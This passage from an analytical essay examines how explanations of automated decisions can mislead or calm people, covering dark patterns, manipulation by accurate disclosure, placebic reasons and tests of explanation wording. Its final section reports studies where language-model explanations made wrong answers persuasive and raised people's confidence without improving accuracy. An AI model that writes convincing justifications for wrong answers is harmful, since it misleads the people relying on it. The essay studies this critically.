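Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable they were. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements, yet they ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to repair the robot if it failed. Participants without AI training preferred the announcements on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. One of them wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

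Ehsan and Riedl conclude that incomprehensible numbers increased both people's trust in the robot and their opinion of its intelligence. The rankings support the claim about intelligence better than the claim about trust. The robot with the numbers ranked last overall. When asked how confident they were that each robot could do its job, the untrained participants ranked it below the robot that announced its moves, and the students had no preference between the two. The evidence of misplaced trust comes mainly from the written comments. The study also differed from a refused loan, because the robots were working for the participants and nobody had to act on what they saw.

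Ehsan and Riedl imagine a system that deliberately explains itself with manipulated numbers to win trust. A lender, for example, could print "Your risk index is 0.6137" on a refusal letter. Some applicants would assume from the four decimal places that the lender had calculated carefully, though the figure contains nothing they can check.

Fluent writing may carry a similar risk. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw charts explaining an AI system's decisions, with or without a text written by a language model. The text raised their ratings of how well they understood the decisions and how much they trusted the system. It may have helped them, but these ratings measure how people felt, and a well-written text that got the reasons wrong might have scored just as well. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* points out the opposite risk, that overcomplicated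 or unfaithful explanations may make people reject a system that would have helped them.

Ehsan and Riedl suggest testing explanations on the kinds of people who will receive them, since pitfalls only show up in use. They also want explanations that make people stop and think, for example by letting them try out what-if questions. Chromik and colleagues, however, treat extra effort as a warning sign. The two positions are compatible if one separates the effort of finding an explanation from the effort of thinking about it. An applicant does useful work by changing the income in an online form and watching the score respond, but not by looking through five menus to find the form.

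### Does it matter whether anyone meant it?

Brignull's definition depended on intent in order to separate tricks from mistakes, but intent soon proved difficult to determine. Gray and colleagues reported in 2018 that designers liked to quote the saying "never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity". They asked whether a well-intentioned design could later become a dark pattern, and whether designers become culpable once they learn that it does harm.

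Gray had dropped the requirement of intent by 2024. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) defines dark patterns as design choices that undermine people's ability to make free and informed decisions, "regardless of the designer's intent". Ehsan and Riedl's paper, which came out about a month later, uses intent to distinguish dark patterns. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave intent out, because they care about outcomes and because outsiders can rarely tell what a designer intended.

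Software testing makes it even harder to tell which explanations are dark patterns. Companies often show two versions of a page to different users and keep the one that performs better. Dark patterns tend to do very well in such tests, as List Apart's *Dark Patterns* observes, because a page that tricks people into doing something gets more of them to do it. A lender that tested its refusal letters and kept the one that brought the fewest phone calls could create a dark pattern without anyone intending it.

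Ehsan and Riedl don't quite settle such cases, because they seem to treat the same incentive as a cause of both dark patterns and accidental pitfalls. They accept that intent can arise from bad incentives, such as putting growth before responsibility, which would make the lender's letter a dark pattern. Elsewhere they say that pressure to win users at all costs leads designers into pitfalls, which would make the letter an accident.

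Intent still matters because a person who deceives customers deserves more blame than one who makes a mistake, and deception and mistakes call for different remedies. A careless designer will probably fix the clerk's screen once someone points out the problem, but a bank that wants to hide its postcode rule will replace one misleading sentence with another, so a regulator would have to keep checking. Calling every bad explanation a dark pattern could also make honest operators defensive when they might otherwise have cooperated.

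For the affected person, however, a test of intent is nearly useless, because the operator holds the emails, meeting notes and test results that would show it. The refused customer in the clerk's case can't know whether a manager had the postcode removed from the screen, a developer kept only the factors that people can change, or the software that picks the reasons picked the wrong one. Whichever it was, the customer waits for the missed payment to disappear and is then refused again.

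It therefore makes sense to judge an explanation by its effects. If it leads people to false beliefs about why they were refused, the operator should correct it, whatever the cause. Applicants shouldn't have to prove that the operator intended to mislead them before they get the real reason. The operator's intent bears on whether it also deserves a fine, and how large.

Judging explanations by their effects has a drawback, because almost any explanation will mislead someone, and an operator can't be responsible for every careless reader. A fair standard would be whether a substantial share of ordinary recipients misunderstand something that matters to them, such as what decided their case or what they could do about it. The operator can find this out by surveying a sample of recipients.

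Regulators can establish intent more easily than applicants can, and they have begun to act against dark patterns. The term entered EU and Californian law in 2022, and Gray and colleagues list several sanctions, including a $245 million judgment against the maker of the game Fortnite for manipulating players into making purchases. These cases mostly concern purchases, consent and location data. The cases closest to explanations of automated decisions are European decisions against companies that misinformed users about the reasons for processing their data.

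An operator's response to a known problem is easier to establish than its original intent, because complaints and changes to a screen or letter can be dated. Suppose the bank learns that customers who follow its clerks' advice keep failing because of their postcode. If it corrects the screen, the original design was probably a mistake. If it leaves the screen unchanged, it is knowingly misleading its customers, even if the design began as an accident.

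## Can an accurate disclosure still manipulate people?

The bank that hid its postcode rule misled customers by leaving out the reason that mattered. Some philosophers think an operator can manipulate people even when it publishes accurate and useful information. Hao Wang started the debate with *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022). Ulrik Franke wrote a critical commentary the same year, Wang replied in 2023, and Michael Klenk then proposed a different account of what the manipulation consists of. They discuss general disclosures about how a system scores everyone, and their main example is a credit score.

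### Wang's argument

The FICO Score, owned by the Fair Isaac Corporation, predicts how likely someone in the United States is to repay debts. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) reports that over 90% of US lenders use it. Much of the algorithm is secret, but the company discloses the main factors. *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) lists them with their weights: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of credit types (10%).

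Suppose a lender turns these into five pieces of advice for the public: pay your bills on time, owe less, keep your old accounts, rarely apply for new credit, and hold several kinds of credit. All five really do raise the score. Wang's argument, in steps that partly follow Klenk's reconstruction, is that publishing such advice can still be manipulation:

1. A published scoring rule shows people what a good borrower does, and the benefits of a high score give them a reason to do it.
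2. People gradually come to see this standard as natural and necessary, and stop asking whether it is arbitrary or unfair. Wang calls this the "objectification" of norms.
3. Their behaviour then benefits the operator and its clients, who have far more power than they do.
4. Exploiting people's weaknesses to steer them towards one's own ends is manipulation.
5. Therefore an accurate disclosure can be manipulation.

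In the second and distinctive step of the argument, Wang thinks that disclosing an algorithm also builds a scientific story around it, which makes its standards look justified. Someone who works hard at their payment history may come to see the score as a measure of how responsible they are, and forget that a company designed it to help lenders make money. The idea comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how institutions get people to police themselves by measuring them against a norm. De Laat had already applied Foucault's ideas to predictive software in *The disciplinary power of predictive algorithms* (2019).

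In the third step, Wang says that lenders can charge disciplined borrowers higher interest at a lower risk of default, but a better score usually gets a borrower cheaper credit. Lenders more plausibly profit from customers who borrow regularly, pay interest and rarely default. Even then, some of the advice doesn't serve the lender, because a customer who owes less pays less interest.

### Franke's objection and Wang's reply

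Franke accepts that disclosure can shape people in this way but doubts that this shows anything is wrong. A credit score may reflect its maker's interests and still be good to have. To judge how much this influence matters, Franke borrows an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick. An act is "in equilibrium" if the person wants to do it and would want to just as much after learning what caused that desire.

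In Franke's first example, a customer plans to buy something on credit because, according to the published rules, some extra debt won't hurt their score if they pay on time. The customer then learns that the rule benefits creditors, who earn interest on the debt, and that paying upfront would be cheaper. They may well pay cash instead, so the original plan was not in equilibrium. In the second example, a customer plans to pay a card bill on time because the score penalises lateness, then learns that the penalty exists because creditors would go bankrupt if people stopped paying. This customer will probably still pay on time, especially if they think credit is useful and couldn't survive without some incentive to repay.

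Franke concludes that people have reason to care about this kind of manipulation to the extent that disclosure leads them into acts like the first. People have different beliefs and values, so they will judge the same score differently. Franke adds that nobody has time to examine the causes of everything they do.

Wang replies that this treats a political matter as a personal one. Individuals needn't reflect on every purchase, but a democracy needs citizens who can reflect when they want to, so society has a duty to build systems that preserve this ability. Wang compares the problem to slavery in nineteenth-century America. Writers sometimes portrayed enslaved people as happy, but even if some were, slavery had to be abolished. Wang also points out that a company can manipulate people without instilling norms, by publishing selected facts about its algorithm to soothe the public and regulators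 and so avoid stricter rules.

The comparison with slavery doesn't answer Franke's objection. Franke asks whether people would act the same way if they knew why they were doing it, which is a more demanding test than whether they are content. The comparison also assumes that credit scoring is unjust, which is part of what the two disagree about. But Wang's worry about the ability to reflect exposes a gap in Franke's answer. Borrowers can apply the equilibrium test only if they know how a rule serves the lender, and a lender can publish all five pieces of advice without telling them this.

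### Klenk's alternative

Klenk agrees with Wang that disclosure can manipulate people, but thinks Wang's reason is wrong. Wang takes the definition of manipulation from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose only necessary condition is actually that the influence is hidden. They treat exploiting weaknesses only as a means of exerting that influence. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits a vulnerability, but by their definition this isn't manipulation, because the threat isn't hidden. Published advice isn't hidden either, so it wouldn't meet their definition.

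Klenk also doubts that a tendency to follow norms is a weakness, because everyone has it and it often serves them well. Klenk thinks disclosure does not make borrowers worse off either, because any unfairness in the scoring system existed before anyone described it. A disclosure that stops people from overthrowing the system deprives them of a benefit, but Klenk distinguishes this from harming them.

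This last distinction is hard to accept. If a disclosure pacified borrowers who would otherwise have won a fairer system, most people would say that it harmed them. Klenk has a better answer, which is that nobody has shown that secrecy would lead to reform. But disclosure can also cost borrowers money. A borrower who responds by taking out a car loan only to improve their credit mix pays interest they would otherwise have avoided.

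Klenk defines manipulation as influence that is meant to be effective but isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. A politician who puts foreign-looking people in an advertisement to stir up hatred is manipulating voters, because the picture isn't meant to show them reasons to vote one way or the other. Klenk calls this the "indifference view", since the manipulator need not wish anyone harm and may not care whether people see good reasons.

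For Klenk, whether a disclosure is manipulative depends on why the operator chose that method of disclosure, which can differ from why it disclosed anything at all. He imagines an organisation that sincerely believes it ought to explain its algorithm and could do so in text or in short videos. Choosing videos because people learn more from them isn't manipulative, but choosing them to win favour with users is, even if the videos are identical. A self-serving explanation can therefore be manipulative even if it informs people, and a sincere one that informs nobody is not.

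### Five definitions applied to one lender

Klenk also summarises definitions by the philosophers Robert Noggle and Anne Barnhill. All five definitions can be applied to the lender that truthfully publishes five ways to raise a score.

| Definition of manipulation | When the lender's advice would be manipulation |
|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: a hidden influence on someone's decisions | If the advice influences borrowers in a way that the lender conceals from them |
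| Wang: exploiting people's vulnerabilities and directing their behaviour to one's own likely benefit | If it stops people who depend on credit from questioning the score, and the lender gains |
| Noggle: an influence meant to make someone violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion | If the lender wants borrowers to believe something unfounded, such as that the score is neutral |
| Barnhill: sometimes, an influence that makes someone act against their own interests | If it leads borrowers to take out loans they don't need |
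| Klenk: an influence that aims to be effective, but not because it reveals reasons | If the lender chose the advice, or its presentation, for some purpose other than helping borrowers see their reasons |

Changing what people do is not enough to make the advice manipulative under any of these definitions. The definitions also require different evidence. Barnhill's depends on information about the borrowers, while under Klenk's, one lender could be manipulative and another not, even if their web pages match word for word.

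That makes Klenk's view difficult for outsiders to apply, since borrowers can't see a lender's motives or whether a bad explanation was deliberate. Klenk acknowledges that it is unclear whose motives count in a company, where a lawyer, a designer and a manager may want different things. Klenk tentatively answers that the wish to reveal reasons needn't be the only motive, but should be strong enough that the company would have chosen the same method in a range of other circumstances. An investigator could compare the method the company picked with the others available. If a lender had tried a clearer page and dropped it because fewer people then applied for loans, that would be good evidence of manipulation.

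The indifference view may also cover too much. Klenk's examples of indifferent motives include publishing information just to satisfy a regulator, or because a software library offered the feature. An employee who copies the legally required wording into a letter without thinking about the reader is careless, but it is odd to call this manipulation when the employee isn't trying to influence the reader.

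### Does the argument prove too much?

Any published rule shapes behaviour. A tax authority publishes its deadlines, benefits when people meet them, and is much more powerful than any taxpayer. Most people come to take the deadlines for granted. Yet publishing them isn't manipulation, and keeping them secret would be far worse. If Wang's argument is to apply to credit scores but not to tax deadlines, disclosure must both set a standard that benefits the powerful and make people less able to question it.

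There is little evidence on whether accurate disclosures manipulate people. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, note that researchers have rarely studied how people respond to learning their own scores. *Equipping entrepreneurs*, a study of online products that help people improve their credit scores, partly supports Wang by arguing that these products cast borrowers as hopeful entrepreneurs. But it also argues that lenders control borrowers through the prices they charge for risk. Higher prices pressure borrowers whether or not they believe in the score.

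Research on workers is mixed. *Algorithmic performance appraisal intensity in hospitals* (2026) argues that staff who understand how an algorithm rates them are more likely to see it as a predictable management rule, which fits Wang's prediction. *Predation, acceleration, and loss of control* (2026) suggests that platform workers who can see how a system works but can't change it may feel even more powerless, which is different from accepting its standards as natural.

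Disclosure can also prompt criticism. People could object to the Finnish lender's use of mother tongue only after someone discovered it. If publishing the rules reliably made customers docile, companies would probably be keen to do it. But *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023; a different Wang) reports that most firms keep their algorithms opaque, citing the risk of gaming.

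A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. "Late payments lower your score" is a fact about an algorithm, and it doesn't imply "Your score shows how responsible you are", which is a judgement about a person. An operator misleads people if it publishes the first statement in a way that encourages them to believe the second, even if it never writes the second one down. But the problem is then the false impression, which a lender could avoid while publishing the same five factors.

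### How much of the problem is power?

Wang stresses that the operator is more powerful than the people it scores. An example without this imbalance can help test how much it matters. A chess federation that publishes its rating formula also teaches players to care about a number, and some will stop wondering whether it measures skill well. This seems fairly harmless, mostly because a player who dislikes the ratings can ignore them and still play chess.

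Without the disclosure, borrowers would still need loans and the lender would still decide who gets them, but borrowers would know even less about how. Most of what is troubling about the credit score therefore comes from the lender's power over people who need credit. Klenk similarly concludes that the fault lies with the underlying system rather than with transparency about it.

The operator decides what to publish, and may prefer five helpful tips to its error rates for different groups. A borrower who concludes from the tips that the score is unfair can't easily go elsewhere when nearly every lender uses it. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency" towards the people the system evaluates. The tips are operational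 transparency, so they help a borrower adapt to the scoring rule without showing whether it is fair.

### Selling the information

In a later paper, Wang and Marijn Sax examine operators that charge for transparency. FICO sells people reports on their own scores, at $19.95 for a report based on one credit bureau's data and $59.85 for all three major bureaus. Buyers can view a report for a month. It rates them on each factor in their score, and a simulator lets them try 24 scenarios, such as applying for a mortgage. Sax and Wang call this "gaming-the-system-as-a-service", because companies that warn about users gaming their algorithms are selling help with doing so. Their other example is a coaching service that the dating app Tinder announced in 2020 at $20 to $50 a month but never launched in that form.

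Their main objection is that a company selling such a product has a reason to keep its system obscure, since nobody would pay for information they could get for free. They also consider it exploitative to profit from people's fear of a bad score, and unfair that those who most need the information may be least able to afford it.

Sax and Wang repeat the claim that selective disclosure can make people less critical, but they don't address Klenk's objections to it. Their complaint about the report's price is also hard to reconcile with Wang's original argument. If disclosure conditions people to accept the score, those who can't afford the report escape this effect. The two positions are consistent only if the report is good for raising one's score but bad for judging whether the score is fair. That may well be true of a report that rates the customer on each factor but doesn't cover whether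 the factors treat everyone fairly.

### What an honest lender would publish

In Klenk's view, an operator that wants to avoid manipulating people has to choose its methods for how well they reveal reasons, which requires learning how its readers think. Facts alone may not be enough. Klenk cites research in which telling people that an advertisement was personalised made no significant difference to their decisions. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen similarly require information to be available, accessible, understandable and relevant for a particular audience and purpose.

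Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that operators should identify and justify the standards built into their systems, as well as being clear. A bank, for example, might explain where its data came from. Wang similarly wants designers to disclose as much as possible and consider who holds power over whom.

To do this, the lender with five pieces of advice would add why each one affects the score, who gains when people follow it, and what following it costs. Beside the fifth, it could write, "Having several kinds of credit helps your score a little, but a loan you don't need will cost you interest, which we earn." It could also say how often the score is wrong and where to complain about it.

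The lender could test the original page, based on Franke's idea of equilibrium, by showing some customers only the five pieces of advice and others the fuller version. If both groups pay their bills on time but only the first takes out unnecessary loans, the short version has been getting people to take out loans they wouldn't have taken had they known who benefited.

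## Do explanations with little content calm people?

A *placebic explanation*, named after the placebo, has the form of a reason but carries no information, as in "We refused your application because it did not qualify." If such explanations calm people as well as real reasons do, an operator has little need to give real reasons.

Researchers have tested whether explanations with little content calm people at a photocopier, users of a nutrition app, customers whose purchases a company had blocked, and people who imagined that a bank had refused them a loan. Telling people the purpose of a decision seems to calm some of them, especially if they can't get the decision changed. The evidence that a reason with no content calms people is much weaker, even though the best-known experiment tested such reasons.

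### The photocopier

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people think about the reasons they hear or just notice that someone has given one. An experimenter in a New York university library approached 120 people who were about to use the photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others heard "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?", where the reason adds nothing because copying is what the machine is for. The rest heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

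| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree to small favours out of habit when the request comes with a reason, even an empty one. They also concluded that people pay attention to the reason when the favour is larger, and that an empty reason is then no more effective than giving no reason.

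Popular accounts tend to leave out the large favour. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Gelman criticises a business book and a news story that treat "because" as a magic word. The famous gap is also a difference of only five people, since 9 of 15 agreed to the small favour when given no reason and 14 of 15 when given the empty one. Gelman puts the standard error of that difference at 14 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 5 and 60 points. Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one. One of the two experimenters also knew what result the researchers expected.

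Folkes ran three more photocopier studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In one, people were less willing to step aside for someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than for someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. The other two, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. Gelman notes that these weren't exact repeats. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one in the business book.

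The consultancy Irrational Labs describes a later test, by Heino and colleagues (2018), in which teenagers had to wear an activity monitor for a week. Some got plain text message reminders, and others got reminders with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". The reasons made no reliable difference to how long the teenagers wore the monitor.

It isn't obvious whether a refused loan is more like the large favour or the small one. The loan matters a great deal to the applicant, like the large favour, where the empty reason achieved nothing. But complaining takes effort, so the easiest course is to do what the lender wants, as with the small favour.

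### A recommendation to eat salad

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea on software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

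Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The remaining ten saw real explanations, which described what the app calculated from the mother's details and gave the level of certainty for a recommendation.

The two groups given explanations generally trusted the app more than the group given none. On six of the eight questions about trust and understanding, the median answer was the same for placebic and real explanations. Real explanations did better on the other two, including the most direct question, whether people trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of those given real explanations and two of those given none. Four people in each group with explanations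 chose the salad, and nobody in the group without them did.

The salad result is less clear evidence than it seems. The app told the placebic group that the recommended meal would work best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the sentence also contains a promise that the meal would work best. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise and ignored the reason. Groups of ten are also too small for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues only described the answers.

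They compare placebic explanations to dark patterns when a company uses them to deceive people, but also suggest a harmless use, as placeholders until an app knows enough about a new user to give a real reason. They recommend that researchers compare real explanations both with placebic ones and with no explanation. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or from getting any explanation at all.

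### Sixteen thousand blocked purchases

In the largest experiment, reported in *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022) worked with a real online shopping platform. They studied how customers respond when a company explains an algorithm's purpose but not how it works. The platform's software checked whether buyers had enough money in their accounts, but it could let highly trusted customers go ahead anyway, on the assumption that they would soon top up.

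INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them* describes an experiment on 16,399 declined purchases, worth about $164 on average. The platform normally told customers that it had blocked the purchase "due to customer-related issues". For every seventh purchase, the researchers added one sentence: "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers."

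Customers who got the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to complain to customer support. When they did contact support, the platform closed their inquiries nearly two hours sooner on average. They were no less likely to complete their purchases. The researchers think the sentence made people less upset, which would explain the fewer complaints and faster resolution. But the sentence may also have changed who complained, since people with complicated problems might have given up.

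According to the summary, every customer who got the standard message contacted customer support. If so, about 93% of the roughly 2,340 customers who got the extra sentence did too, and the sentence prevented about 170 complaints. But it is hard to believe that nobody in the larger group, which got the standard message, gave up. The researchers may have drawn their sample in a way that favoured people who complain, in which case the 7.4% doesn't apply to customers in general. They don't explain the sampling in the summary.

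The standard message's "due to customer-related issues" has the form of a reason but almost no content. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, the researchers' webinar abstract for MSI, calls such a message placebic. The experiment therefore compared a purpose explanation with an almost empty one, and the purpose explanation did better. The abstract also reports that purpose explanations protected customer satisfaction better than placebic ones. Both results count against the popular idea that any reason will do.

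A drop in complaints may not harm customers. Many complaints achieve nothing, and since purchases didn't fall, customers may have lost little by making fewer inquiries. But the researchers didn't test, on the platform, the kind of message that would probably have helped most, such as "Your account balance is too low for this purchase." That message is shorter than the sentence about financial well-being, and customers would know from it what to do. The experiment therefore didn't measure how many more purchases it would have saved.

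The stated purpose is also open to doubt, because software that makes exceptions for people considered likely to pay seems to protect the company at least as much as its customers.

### Second chances and unfair reasons

Tomaino and colleagues also ran online experiments. In one, participants made mistakes in a test of visual perception. Some then got a mechanistic explanation, which told them where they had gone wrong, while others got a general statement of purpose or no explanation. Among people who could retake the test, those given the mechanistic explanation were more likely to do so and more satisfied. People who couldn't retake it found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying, and preferred either to no explanation.

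An operator can influence which of these situations people think they are in. A refused applicant who doesn't know they can appeal is like a participant with no second chance, and may be content with a statement of purpose. If a lender's letter doesn't mention the appeal procedure, applicants will probably find its vague reason more acceptable.

In the next experiment, participants unexpectedly got extra questions at the end. Some read that the questions served a scientific aim, while others read that the researchers had singled out certain participants to get more unpaid work from them. People preferred the scientific reason but found even the unfair one more satisfying than no reason.

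The unfair reason was at least informative, so this last result doesn't show that people will accept any explanation. They may have valued the candour. If so, an operator with an embarrassing reason might do better to admit it than to say nothing. But the stakes were only a few minutes of extra work. An applicant who learns that a bank refused a loan for an unfair reason has more to be angry about, and perhaps grounds to sue.

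In the final experiment, everyone learned the purpose of the extra questions. Some participants learned nothing more, some also learned how the algorithm had selected people to answer them, and others read that it was "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained". Participants rated the black-box version as the least fair and least satisfying. They rated the purpose alone as highly as the purpose with an explanation of the selection. This gives operators who can't explain their system an incentive to avoid the subject instead of admitting it.

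The researchers recognise the ethical problem. "This might offer less forthcoming firms a transparency workaround," they write, although they add that purpose explanations could also be seen as a more flexible way to be transparent. In an earlier version of *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm*, they note that people perceive these explanations as fair even though an algorithm with a fair goal may work in an unfair way. They suggest that regulators teach consumers about this difference. That would help people ask better questions, but they still couldn't see how the algorithm works.

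Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Service Rejection and its Impact on Customer Satisfaction*, also found that explaining why an AI system had made a decision (a purpose explanation) reduced consumers' dissatisfaction with a rejection more than explaining how. In their three experiments, consumers were generally less satisfied when an AI system rejected them than when a person did, because they blamed the AI system more. The difference disappeared when the rejection seemed to rest on moral grounds. Tomaino and colleagues, by contrast, had found that explaining why was at best as satisfying as explaining how, and less satisfying when people could act on the explanation of how.

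These experiments mostly measured satisfaction. A company cares about that, but a satisfied customer may still have the wrong idea of what happened.

### Choosing the explanation that people criticise least

Companies often test several explanations on users and keep the one that users like best. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) asked what happens when the decision being explained is unfair. An explanation that reveals the unfairness should attract more criticism, so a company trying to minimise criticism would reject it.

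In June 2020, 800 members of a consumer panel imagined that they had applied to a bank for €1,500 and that its algorithm had refused. For half of them, the algorithm was sexist. They had the details of a real woman in a set of German credit records whom John-Mathews's model refused but would have accepted as a man, and they learned that the algorithm used gender. The other half had the same details, but their algorithm didn't use gender. Within each half, John-Mathews assigned 100 people to each of four versions:

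- no explanation;
- a table of the points that the algorithm gave for each fact, with the number needed for a loan;
- a bar chart of how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant, calculated with Shapley values, the method behind SHAP;
- two counterfactual explanations, about the size and the length of the loan.

Participants could comment freely on the decision, and John-Mathews counted the critical comments. Participants also rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it, and said whether they wanted to contest it.

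| Explanation | Critical comments, sexist algorithm | Critical comments, algorithm without gender | Wanted to contest, sexist algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | not reported | 58% |
| Points table | 51% | 35% | 55% |
| Bar chart | 55% | 44% | 66% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% | 37% |

Counterfactual explanations reduced critical comments about the sexist decision from 55% to 38%. People who got them also made no more critical comments when the algorithm was sexist than when it wasn't. John-Mathews concludes that a company that chose its explanation by users' reactions would pick the one that revealed the least unfairness, possibly without meaning to hide anything.

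The reasoning is sound, but the statistical evidence is weaker. John-Mathews compared three explanations with no explanation on four measures, and only the drop in critical comments was statistically significant. One significant result in twelve comparisons could be due to chance. The share of people who wanted to contest the decision appeared to fall from 58% to 37%, but this difference was not significant. Ratings of fairness hardly changed, so the counterfactual explanations seem to have made people less critical without convincing them that the decision was fair.

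The points table also has a flaw, at least as John-Mathews prints it in the appendix. The applicant needs 210 points, and her seven facts add up to 243, enough for the loan, but the text below the table adds only six figures and gives a total of 201. The table gives men 39 points and women 37, and even with the lower total, two more points wouldn't have got a man the loan. A careful participant could therefore have concluded that the algorithm was sexist but that its sexism hadn't decided this case.

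The counterfactuals could not reveal the sexism, because John-Mathews used only facts that an applicant could change. Both halves of the panel therefore read the same explanation, that the algorithm would have accepted a loan of between €3,000 and €4,000, or one repaid in under 12 months instead of 26. A counterfactual about the applicant's sex would have revealed the sexism, as one did in the Finnish case. The experiment is evidence about counterfactuals chosen to be useful as advice. Lenders are likely to choose the same kind, because they can present them as a service to the customer.

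Participants with higher education were more likely to notice the sexism. Among those who saw the points table or the bar chart, 78% wanted to contest the sexist decision and 47% wanted to contest the other one. Among participants without higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%. The less educated group also tended to object to automated decisions in general, for example by calling them arbitrary, while the more educated group criticised details of how the algorithm worked. If only people who are good at reading charts can see the discrimination in an explanation, it does little to protect everyone else.

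### Seeing only one explanation

A refused applicant usually gets one explanation and has nothing to compare it with. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) found in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* that this lack of comparison matters. In three experiments, participants read about people who had received an unfavourable automated decision about a loan, a promotion, a car insurance premium, a seat on an overbooked flight or a frozen bank account. The explanations came in four styles: lists of factors, counterfactuals, the most similar past case, and statistics about how different groups had fared.

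The style of explanation affected how just the decisions seemed mainly when people saw several styles. When they saw the same style repeatedly, differences between the situations obscured any effect. Binns and colleagues conclude that there may be no best way to explain an automated decision.

That conclusion covers only how just a decision seems, since they deliberately didn't examine how faithfully the explanations described a real model. They also warn that an explanation could exploit people's biases to make a decision seem more just than it is. Their findings suggest that people have trouble recognising a poor explanation without a better one to compare it with. A company that asks customers to compare several letters may therefore get opinions they wouldn't have formed from the one letter they receive.

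An explanation may affect people even if they never read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing they could look up an explanation made people feel that they understood an algorithm. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A lender that ends its letter with "You can ask us for the other factors" might reassure many people who never ask, though the offer still helps those who do.

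### When explaining lowers confidence

Explanations don't always reassure people. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied explanations of software agents that choose actions based on programmed beliefs and goals. Suppose an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six points, including that a colleague called Ann was out of her office and that the agent prefers the kitchen's coffee to the shop's. If someone asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card instead, the answer needs only two points, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

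Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the shorter kind of answer, and that it made them trust the system more and feel more confident that the system was correct. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse. The participants were judging an agent's behaviour and had not had an application refused. Still, the result makes it unlikely that operators can calm people just by giving them longer explanations.

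In John-Mathews's experiment, people who saw the bar chart rated the sexist decision as less fair, and trusted it less, than the decision that ignored gender. An honest explanation of a sexist decision should have this effect, but researchers who treat higher trust as success would count it as a failure.

### Persuasive text from language models

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how well such justifications persuade people who use AI for advice. They showed more than 200 participants an AI system's answers with explanations. Some answers were correct, while others were wrong and came with explanations designed to make them convincing. Participants trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the correct ones.

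The most effective of these explanations imitated an expert by citing sources or statistics, keeping a neutral tone, and using reasoning that suited the subject. People were misled more easily when a question was hard, and more easily in factual fields such as medicine and business than in mathematics or law. Participants who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI were more susceptible. Trust gradually fell when people repeatedly noticed misleading explanations.

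In the experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants had to judge how large an AI model's error was in a particular case. All of them saw the inputs, a SHAP list of factors and some performance figures. Some also read a language model's explanation of the case, while others read a true placebo, an explanation the same language model had written about a different case.

| Text from the language model | Correct answers | Average confidence |
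|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. Texts about the right case made people more confident, and placebo texts about the wrong case did so almost as much, although that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The placebo texts came so close partly because the real ones didn't help people answer correctly. If the real texts had contained information people needed for the task, replacing them with texts about another case should have lowered accuracy.

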